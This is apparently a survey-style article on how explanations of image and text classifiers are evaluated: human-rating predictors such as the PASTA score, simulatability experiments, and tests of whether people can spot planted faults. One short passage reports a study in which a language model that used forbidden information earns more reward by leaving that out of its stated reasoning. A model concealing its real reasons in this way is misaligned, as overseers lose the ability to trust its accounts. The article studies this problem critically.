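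The researchers trained the small network to predict the most common of the five human ratings, and penalised it for missing that target and for putting explanations in the wrong order. They kept the images and methods in the test set out of the training set, so a good result could not come from memorising them.

To compare predictions with human ratings, they used quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance. On a five-point scale, two ratings that differ by d points earn a credit of 1 − d²/16. An exact match earns 1, a difference of one point 0.94, two points 0.75 and four points nothing. Then

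kappa = (average credit − chance credit) / (1 − chance credit)

where chance credit is what the two sets of ratings would earn if someone paired them at random. If the average credit is 0.90 and chance credit is 0.80, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Question | PASTA score (SigLIP version) | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| How I would explain it | 0.47 | 0.85 |
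| Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Understandable to many people | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Change after slight alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Change after heavy alteration | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The scores in the human column are probably too high. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared a randomly selected annotator with the mode of the five ratings, and they don't mention removing that annotator's own rating, which would make agreement more likely. If five people rated at random, using every grade equally often, each would match the mode about 46% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.32. With their own ratings excluded, these figures would be 20% and 0. A rough correction, which treats the mode as if it were an average, lowers the 0.85 on the first question to about 0.76. This is still far above the program's 0.47, so the program is a weak substitute for another annotator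 on that question and a very weak one on the rest.

The researchers also compared the PASTA score with an earlier system that imitates human-drawn saliency maps. The two rankings of three methods disagree on the order of the top two, Grad-CAM and RISE, though the researchers describe the rankings as consistent. The PASTA score puts those two almost level. Both rankings place Guided Backpropagation clearly last, which counts in the score's favour because that method's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

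### Optimising explanations for approval

A score that a computer can calculate is also a score that a computer can maximise. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this with RISE, which normally rates each random mask by the classifier's confidence in the label when it sees the masked image. They replaced that rating with a mixture:

rating of a mask = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence

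At λ = 0, the method is ordinary RISE. With a mixture of both terms, the maps located objects slightly better and had fewer vague areas. At λ = 1, the maps began to mark areas that had no basis in the classifier's behaviour and to leave out others. The researchers warn of this failure, which is unsurprising because the formula no longer includes the classifier's confidence at that setting. The score also favoured large heatmaps.

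The only information the PASTA score receives about the classifier is a picture of the explanation and the predicted label, so it would give the muzzle map the same score whether the classifier relied on the muzzle or the snow. Better training data would not solve this problem, because human raters can't tell the difference either. A program that reproduced their ratings perfectly would still give a high score to a false map that looks right.

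The ratings depended little on faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues computed faithfulness in four ways, and its correlations with ratings on the first question ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. In another experiment, they chose the explanation with the highest PASTA score for each image and found that average faithfulness did not fall (0.063, against 0.058 for all methods). They conclude that the score can improve explanations without making them less faithful. But average faithfulness was close to zero in both cases, so it had little room to fall.

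In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of the explanation method to improve the match with human judgement. They trained a model that answers questions about pictures, and rewarded it for the share of its saliency that fell inside human-drawn boxes. They treat a high share as evidence of faithful reasoning. The share rose from 19% to 30%, compared with 25% for similar training without this reward. Accuracy across nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the reward than without it.

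The better accuracy suggests that the model learned to use more relevant regions. The overlap can't establish this by itself, because training might change the map without changing what determines the answer. Gong and colleagues checked the faithfulness of their maps by deleting the marked pixels, but on a model that had not yet had the new training.

Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes training in which the reward system cannot detect whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful. A model that used forbidden information can then get a higher reward by not mentioning this in its explanation.

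### When the model reasons differently from people

The snow map illustrates the central objection to all these scores, which is that a faithful explanation should score badly if the model doesn't reason like a person. Some scoring rules explicitly penalize such explanations. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a model grade heatmaps from 0 to 5, and reserves the top grade for maps that cover the entire object and none of the background. A map therefore gets a lower grade the more clearly it shows a classifier's reliance on snow.

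Low scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. On pancreas scans, the six methods that Zhang and colleagues tested with ResNet-18 had an average IoU of only 0.06 to 0.12 with the tumour marks. The methods may be bad at finding tumours. However, the scans with tumours came from one source and the healthy scans from another, which the researchers acknowledge could introduce a bias. A classifier could partly separate the two groups by differences in how the images were made, and a faithful map would then mark places where there is no tumour. A low IoU can therefore result from either a bad map or a bad classifier.

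An explanation can also match human judgement when the model has learned nothing useful. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in a second test by shuffling the labels before training. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. Integrated gradients and the simpler gradient times input also preserved the digit's shape. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for ones from a network trained on the correct labels.

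The digit remains visible because both methods multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's own value. The black background has a pixel value of zero, so only the digit can show up, whatever the network has learned. A person asked to mark the evidence for the digit "zero" would mark the digit too, so the overlap would be high. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from one of the network's last layers, did change substantially when the labels were random.

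In the opposite case, the explanation looks wrong although both it and the model are right. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases like "no more problems". The word "fit" counted towards a negative one, because people tend to mention it when a product doesn't fit. These patterns were real, since the classifiers did well on new reviews and the researchers selected only words whose removal significantly worsened performance.

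The study then tested 300 people in six groups of 50. The group without help judged the direction of such words correctly 50% of the time. They got the direction right and also agreed that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases. Both results are no better than guessing. If people had rated the explanation "problems, therefore positive" for agreement with their own reasoning, they would surely have given it a low score.

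One group saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They made more correct judgements than the group without help, but did not find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Adding example reviews or typical phrases to the chart improved both judgements and opinions of the system. Explaining an odd-looking explanation further is better than replacing it with a more agreeable one, which here would have hidden a fact about the reviews.

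Plausibility still has some value, because a faithful explanation is useless to people who can't make sense of it. Kazmierczak and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring human perception, and they propose using the PASTA score alongside a measure of faithfulness. When two explanations do equally well on a good test of faithfulness, it is reasonable to pick the one that people find easier to read. Ratings of how easy an explanation is to understand suit this purpose better than ratings of agreement, which also penalise faithful explanations that surprise people. The annotators treated ease and agreement as different questions, giving average ratings of 3.46 for ease and 2.83 for agreement. Ease is one of the qualities that the PASTA score predicts badly.

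### Language models as stand-in raters

A general-purpose language model can replace a specially trained scoring program and rate explanations without human examples to learn from. It works well for some narrow tasks. Qu and colleagues asked the language model BART whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative in a product review, and its estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's intuitions. They suggest using such a model to detect explanations that will puzzle people and need further explanation. This use is fairly safe because it doesn't require assuming that the puzzling explanations are wrong.

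Judging whole explanations is harder. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations for eight qualities while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. To check these ratings, 48 people rated six explanations of a single case about whether a telephone customer would leave. The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.69. This is encouraging, but one case is a narrow basis for trusting more than 138,000 model ratings, and the researchers do not present the tool as a direct substitute for human assessment.

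GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness are especially doubtful. They correlated at −0.13 with a computed test that removes the supposedly important features. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. The prompt named the method and the type of classifier, so the ratings may largely reflect what GPT-5.4 had learned about their reputations. The ratings did correlate strongly (up to 0.75) with stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may be partly because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both faithfulness ratings and stability.

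Language models can also agree with people for poor reasons. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that larger models agreed more closely with human raters of recommendation explanations. But people and models both tended to rate longer texts higher (the correlation between length and rating was 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models), so length may explain some of the agreement.

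Agreement also varies with the format of the explanation being judged. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human annotators on 192 trials. Agreement scores were 0.84 for explanations that listed features with their values, 0.75 for free text and 0.73 for formal logic.

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three language models rated the trustworthiness of explanations that other models had written about their own answers. The ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were closely correlated (0.86), but those from Gemma3-27B correlated with neither (0.01 and −0.09), so a study's conclusion could depend on which judge it used. None of the three correlated significantly with the human ratings, and the highest correlation for trustworthiness was 0.51. However, the published significance levels imply only about a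 dozen data points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Researchers have also used language models in place of people to test whether explanations help someone predict a classifier's output. *ConSim* (2025) does this at a much larger scale and treats the results as an approximation that can show where a study with real people would be worth the money.

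## Testing whether people can predict the model

In a test of simulatability, researchers show participants some of the model's outputs with explanations, then ask them to predict its outputs for new inputs. They compare these predictions with the model's actual outputs, so a false map can't get a good score merely because it looks right. Someone who has studied only muzzle maps of the husky classifier will probably predict "husky" for a husky in the snow, and be wrong.

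### The model's output is the target

Participants have to predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs, but accurate models make few mistakes. If a classifier labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, a participant who ignores the explanations and names the animal will predict 95% of its outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Naming the correct label then scores 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. However, participants see the model fail far more often than it would in normal use.

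### Hiding the explanation during the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described a test in which the participant sees both the new input and its explanation. With many explanation methods, this makes the task trivial. For example, a map could colour the top left corner of the photograph whenever the classifier's output is "wolf", and the bottom right corner whenever it is "husky". After a few examples, participants would predict every output without knowing that the classifier relies on snow. This is answer leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer to the test question without conveying how the model works. Colin and colleagues use much the same example to justify hiding explanations during the test.

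Real explanations can also give away the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which almost reveals the output. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a program that took the place of their participants. When the program received each case with its LIME explanation, it correctly predicted 94.2% of the outputs after 16 training examples and 100% after 100. Without explanations, it reached only 88.7% after 1,000 examples. The perfect score suggests that each explanation almost contains the answer.

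Leakage makes some impressive results hard to interpret. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a text classifier that finds its own concepts and computes the label from them. Twenty-four people classified texts without help, then predicted the model's outputs with an explanation in view. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news articles. But the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to the competing classes, so participants could probably work out the label by comparing them. People mostly rated the concepts from a rival method, ProtoTEx, as the least comprehensible of the four methods compared, yet its explanations still brought accuracy on beer reviews to 95.0%. Practice may also have contributed, because the round without explanations always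 came first.

In one kind of test, Hase and Bansal showed explanations only while participants were learning. Their 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In a second kind of test, participants saw a case with its output and explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of that case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this second kind of test to explanations that language models write about their own answers.

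The experiment tested five explanation methods on two classifiers, one that judged the sentiment of film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME improved people's accuracy in predicting the income classifier by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each case with a typical one improved their accuracy on edited cases by almost 10 points. The other 18 of the 20 published comparisons showed no significant effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 would look significant even if no explanation helped, so these two results are weak evidence.

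Colin and colleagues object that everyone in this experiment first saw the examples without explanations, so practice could have inflated the improvement. But practice can't have had a large effect, because accuracy barely changed with most of the methods.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. They analysed the results of the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and some attention checks. Each person worked with one of three classifiers:

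- The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, as in the original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.
- The leaf classifier distinguished two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart by the shape of the leaf. Participants had to find out which details it used, such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
- The fox classifier was a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the researchers wanted to know whether explanations would help people understand its mistakes.

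Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did three rounds, so each person studied 15 images and made 21 predictions. They could look back at the current round's five images, which reduced the role of memory. They never saw the correct labels, and the test images had no explanations. For the huskies and foxes, the classifier was wrong about half of the images. The researchers did not control for prior knowledge of leaves, because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

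The study used eight groups of about 30 people for each classifier. Six groups saw maps from different saliency methods, and one saw no explanation. The eighth saw a control map that marked whatever stands out to the eye in the photograph. The researchers computed this map without the classifier, so it served as a placebo explanation.

The researchers measured the benefit with a score called Utility:

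Utility = accuracy of people who studied explanations / accuracy of people who did not

A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. With Grad-CAM maps, participants correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the husky classifier's outputs in the three rounds, while those without explanations correctly predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34. The table gives the overall scores, with those significantly better than no explanation in bold.

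| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps clearly helped with the biased classifier and the control map did not, so the benefit can't have come just from having a map. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control group scored below the baseline on huskies. But the gap was only three percentage points, which is too small to establish this with groups of 30.

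Plain gradients' Utility score of 1.13 on leaves looks modest partly because the score had little room to rise. People without explanations already predicted 75% of the leaf classifier's outputs on average, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33, slightly below Grad-CAM's 1.34 on huskies. The two results are closer when measured as a share of the possible improvement, of which Grad-CAM achieved 54% on huskies and plain gradients 39% on leaves.

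Plain gradients tied for last place among the six methods on huskies and for first place on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect the difference depends on the size of the features. Plain gradients tend to break a large area such as snow into scattered dots that are hard to recognise as background. Grad-CAM draws broad patches, which suit snow but are too coarse for the veins of a leaf. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image, was the only method to help significantly in both cases.

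None of the six methods produced maps that improved accuracy on the foxes. Average accuracy was between 54% and 60% with the maps and 60% without any explanation.

### Why the maps may have failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons. The first was that the fox maps were less faithful, but a test that erased the marked pixels did not distinguish them from the others. On huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure, and two other computed measures predicted usefulness no better. Baer and colleagues, who could set faithfulness exactly, later found that it did affect people's predictions. The computed measures may therefore not capture faithfulness well, and the earlier experiment doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

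The second possible reason was the complexity of the maps, which the researchers estimated by compressing each one as a JPEG, since simpler pictures produce smaller files. Simpler maps were more useful on huskies, but the results on leaves were inconclusive. The fox maps were not significantly more complex than the others, so complexity does not explain their failure.

The researchers favoured the third explanation, that a map shows which parts of an image the model relies on but not which features of those parts. If a map marks a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their size, shape or colour matters. This should be a bigger problem when the marked regions look alike in both classes. To test this, they compared the marked regions in each class using a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Similarity was between 0.24 and 0.31 for huskies and wolves, and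 between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes. Across all 18 combinations of method and classifier, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and Utility.

This correlation looks strong, but the 18 points come from only six methods and three sets of images. Anything else that set the foxes apart would also have produced a negative correlation. High similarity also doesn't always make a map useless. On leaves, the maps from integrated gradients marked regions that looked more alike (0.411) than those in any of the fox maps, but the maps still helped people significantly.

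The fox task may also have been hard whatever explanation people were given. One rule about snow covers nearly everything the husky classifier does, including its mistakes, but there may be no rule for the fox classifier's mistakes that a person could learn from 15 photographs. If so, even a perfectly faithful and clear explanation would have failed this test.

### Showing what the model sees

Concept-based explanations aim to show what a network has detected in an image, as well as where. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) cut images into smaller crops and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that recurred across them. It treated each pattern as a concept and showed people the crops where it was strongest, along with a map of where the concept appeared in the current image. In one example, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two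 most influential concepts were dirt and something like ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow. An ordinary saliency map could mark the astronaut's legs without revealing either concept.

Fel and colleagues repeated the three prediction tests with new participants, in groups of 22 to 32 people. On the husky classifier, people who saw the full CRAFT explanations correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the outputs, for a Utility score of 1.53 out of a possible 1.63. When people saw the concepts without the location maps, Utility was 1.38, about the same as for Grad-CAM. On leaves, Utility with the full explanations was 1.15, barely above the score for the best saliency maps.

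These scores use the baseline group from the earlier experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants could have affected them. The improvement on huskies is probably too large for those differences alone to explain it. It shows that concepts and their locations can work well together when a classifier has one obvious fault.

CRAFT also failed on the foxes, with a Utility of 0.87. It should have helped if the missing "what" had been the only problem. But its image crops may not have conveyed a difference as subtle as the one between two kinds of fox, so the result weakens the hypothesis without refuting it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) considers a second hypothesis, that the model itself may need to reason more like a person before people can follow it.

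### Noticing features without predicting outputs

An experiment with a less obviously flawed classifier gave a similarly weak result. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a network that recognises 20 kinds of object. They asked 64 people with a technical background whether it would detect the cat or horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three and falsely detected it in three. Half the participants saw saliency maps with the examples, but nobody saw one for the new photograph.

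People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and was less than one extra correct prediction in 14. The maps did not make participants more confident. Showing half of the participants the network's numerical scores for the examples had no significant effect.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. The researchers asked participants which features the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into features that a map could mark, such as legs or ears, and general ones, such as background or lighting. Features that a map could mark made up 84% of the answers with maps and 55% without. Participants therefore learned something from the maps, but it did little to help them predict the outputs.

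Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Someone who knows that a horse's legs matter to the network doesn't know how much, or what will happen when grass hides them. A map of a missed horse usually shows very little, because there was little evidence for the network to find. Contrast, brightness and similar properties can also affect the output, but they don't belong to any one part of the image, and maps may draw attention away from them.

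Participants also overestimated the network, predicting a correct result in 67% of cases when it was correct in only 43%. Even with maps, they predicted 49% of its false detections and 44% of its misses, when chance would give 50%. The researchers warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each type of error, partly because the test included no photographs in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent. But if the pattern is real, it is worrying, because people most need to anticipate the network's errors.

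### Concept-based explanations in recent tests

Recent studies have done little to settle whether concepts help people predict a model's outputs better than maps do. *ConEx* (2026) reports a study of concept-based explanations with 58 participants, but it measured how well they recognised concepts. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They could do this well by comparing pictures, even if they could not predict the model's outputs.

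*ConSim* used language models in place of participants. It claimed to be the first work to apply simulatability to concept-based explanations, but the CRAFT experiment had already done so with people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) then reproduced the main pattern of the ConSim results in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, but found two serious problems with the approach.

In these tests, a language model reads about a text classifier and then predicts its outputs for new texts. Poché and colleagues compared explanations based on concepts, word importance scores and written reasons. Adding explanations to the prompt improved predictions only slightly for three of the four language models and made them worse for the fourth. A prompt containing only the task and the class names was enough for more than 70% accuracy on several datasets.

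The 70% score is surprising because the classifier was wrong about half of the test texts. The language model would have scored 50% by giving the correct label every time. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of the classifier's outputs. Presumably both systems make the same mistakes on some texts. Balancing the test items therefore doesn't guarantee that success comes from knowledge of the model, so researchers still need a group without explanations. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model could rely less on its own judgement.

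ConSim replaced the class names with labels like "Class_0" so that the language model would have to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as the concept "surgeon" when the classifier's output is "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it outperformed every real concept-based method because it revealed which profession "Class_0" stood for. The test texts had no explanations, so hiding explanations during the test does not prevent leakage when researchers also disguise the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully prevent it either, since synonyms can also reveal the classes.

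Colin and colleagues showed participants the real class names, so their results don't have this weakness. The language models in the 2026 experiments were also fairly small (at most 15 billion parameters) and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend that any test with disguised classes include an explanation that only leaks the label, to measure the score that leakage alone produces.

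## Testing whether people can find what is wrong with a classifier

A person who can predict a classifier's outputs may not realise that anything is wrong with it. Someone who has learned that snow leads to the output "wolf" can predict the husky classifier well, but still has to recognise that snow is a bad reason for the label. Researchers therefore test separately whether people can find faults.

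Some studies show people a single output and ask whether it is wrong. Others show a sample of outputs and ask whether the model is fit for use or what is wrong with it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another. Even good classifiers make mistakes, so spotting one error doesn't show that the model is defective. A tester might also reject the husky classifier for making too many mistakes without noticing that it relies on snow in the background. With an agent that takes many steps, people also have to find the step where the failure began.

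### Planting a fault

As with the husky classifier, researchers usually build the fault in on purpose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds:

- **Spurious backgrounds.** They gave each class its own background in the training pictures, for example by placing all birds against the sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest.
- **Wrong labels.** They changed the labels of some or all of the training pictures.
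- **Reset weights.** They replaced some of a trained network's weights with random starting values, as a programming mistake might do.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave a sound model pictures of a kind that its training had not covered.

A planted fault may not affect a model's predictions, so researchers have to check that it does. Adebayo and colleagues tested the bird and dog classifier on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, and it gave the label associated with the background 97% of the time. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) suggest testing the faulty model on unaltered data, where it should do much worse than a model without the fault.

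Resetting a model's weights makes its outputs wrong, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the problem. Explanations are more useful for models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons, such as a classifier that relies on backgrounds that also appear in the test pictures.

Idahl and colleagues found four ways earlier studies had used planted faults. Some showed people a faulty model, with or without explanations, and asked whether they trusted it and what it relied on. Others showed two models with similar test scores, only one of them faulty, and asked people to choose between them. In other studies, people removed features or corrected explanations, and researchers measured how much the model improved. Finally, some researchers corrupted part of the training data, for example by flipping 10% of the labels, and counted how many corrupted examples an explanation method helped uncover.

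A planted fault should also look natural, or people will notice it in the raw data. One earlier study inserted the word "text" at random places in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones, which made the sentences ungrammatical. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review containing the word "movie". The remaining reviews were all genuine, but "movie" now appeared only in positive ones. A model trained on them was right only 47.5% of the time on test reviews containing "movie", about the same as guessing.

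### What the husky experiment found

Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the husky classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw explanations of the predictions and answered again. Three independent judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named the snow or the background.

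Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Those last two counts add up to 28, so at least one student mentioned the snow and still trusted the classifier.

This is good evidence that explanations can help people name a defect, although practice may account for some of the improvement. The fault was also easy to find, since almost half the students suspected the snow from the pictures and labels alone, and one simple rule explained both mistakes. Maps did not help people in this way with the misclassified foxes.

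The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students never judged a sound classifier. Perhaps they would have trusted any classifier less after looking closely at its explanations.

### Fifty-four quality testers

Adebayo and colleagues included a model with nothing wrong with it in their study. They asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The classifiers sorted dogs into ten breeds. For each question, testers saw pictures of four breeds with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also chose a reason from a list or wrote their own.

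The table gives the published median ratings, with averages in brackets where available.

| Map | Sound model | Spurious backgrounds | Random training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) | 2 (1.31) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) | 1 (1.94) |

The last column must contain an error, because ratings with a median of 2 can't average 1.31 on this scale. The medians for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are probably swapped. Testers also rejected the model with a reset top layer and the one that labelled unfamiliar breeds.

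The researchers conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. This fits the reasons testers gave for rejecting the models with random labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds. But the labels in those cases were visibly wrong, so testers hardly needed the maps. The maps might not have helped with wrong labels, because in a separate comparison, a training picture's map looked much the same whether the model had learned the correct label for it or the wrong one.

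The model with spurious backgrounds is a better test of the maps. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so most of its labels were presumably right. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, testers rated this model 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the sound one. Most also said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. So some testers probably noticed the defect from the maps, although others still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, however, testers rated the defective model slightly higher on average than the sound one.

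The study had no condition without maps, so it can't show how much of the difference the maps caused. The replaced backgrounds may also have looked odd enough to make testers suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about, because they couldn't tell which were wrong.

### Separating skill from readiness to reject

A tester who rejects every model will catch every defective one. Researchers therefore need to measure how often people reject sound models as well as how often they reject defective ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of skill called d-prime.

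The theory assumes that each model arouses some amount of suspicion in the tester, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Suspicion varies from model to model, following one bell curve for sound models and another of the same width for defective ones. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d-prime = z(share of defective models rejected) − z(share of sound models rejected)

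Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, giving 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%.

Suppose one group of testers rejects 80% of defective models and 60% of sound ones. Its d-prime is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59. Another group rejects 60% of defective models and 20% of sound ones, so its d-prime is 0.25 + 0.84, or 1.09. The first group catches more defective models only because it is more willing to reject models. If half the models are defective, the first group makes the right decision 60% of the time and the second 70%.

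In the husky experiment, the share of students who did not trust the classifier rose from 63% to 89%. We can't calculate d-prime from these figures because the experiment had no sound classifier for comparison. The number of students who named the snow rose from 12 to 25, which is more convincing because students could not work out what the classifier relied on from general suspicion alone.

D-prime is infinite if testers reject all the defective models or none of the sound ones, so researchers usually adjust those counts slightly. It is also very imprecise when each person judges only a few models.

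Even a skilled tester will raise many false alarms if defects are rare. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, 50 of them defective, and its testers perform like the second group. They will reject 30 of the defective models and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 14% of the rejected models will be defective. In a study where half the models were defective, the same testers would be right about 75% of the models they rejected. The proportion of defective models can also affect people's threshold for rejecting a model. Four of the five model conditions in the dog-breed study were faulty, and testers who noticed this may have become more willing to reject models.

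### Naming what the model relies on

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked people to make a simpler diagnosis, with only two possible answers. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it. For some networks the word always matched the picture, while for others it was often or always random. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without words. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture.

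Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at saliency maps for four images at a time, made with either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the word were to the model. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were very confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not, so someone who saw only one kind of map could not have known whether to trust it.

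The researchers contrast the maps with their own method, TCAV, which calculates how strongly a named concept, such as "striped", influences a network's prediction of a class. Its scores closely matched what the networks had learned. But the workers never saw these scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested a more practical decision, the choice between two models. Both were meant to detect buses and trains, but the training data for one had cars, vans and trucks in place of buses and trains. The participants, who had some experience of machine learning, studied 32 examples with both models' outputs. They then answered 15 questions, mostly about which model was more likely to classify a particular image correctly.

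The researchers recruited 43 people and divided them into seven groups, one of which saw no maps. Each of the other six saw one kind of map (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial "oracle" map), either with the examples only or with both the examples and the test questions. The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules so that, during the test, the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right answer.

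| Maps | Accuracy with maps on examples only | Accuracy with maps on examples and test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps scored 67.8%, and none of the six differences from this baseline was statistically significant. The groups had five to seven members each, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The published margins of error, about ten points, are also too narrow because the calculation treats each person's 15 answers as independent. Still, even the oracle maps did not bring people close to a perfect score. Participants had to work out for themselves what the highlighting meant, and they interpreted it in very different ways.

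In their written descriptions, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars or other vehicles for its target, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. So some people could describe the defect, but this did not clearly improve their choices about individual images.

Maps may also have distracted people. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output. The simplest pattern was that blurring did not change the output "no bus or train". Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. Some of the others developed theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

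### Faults that nobody suspects

The workers who compared pictures with words knew the two possible answers in advance, but developers often don't know what to look for. A follow-up by Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested saliency maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples. All three were ineffective when users did not know the spurious signal beforehand, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps could also make a model appear to rely on a spurious signal when it did not.

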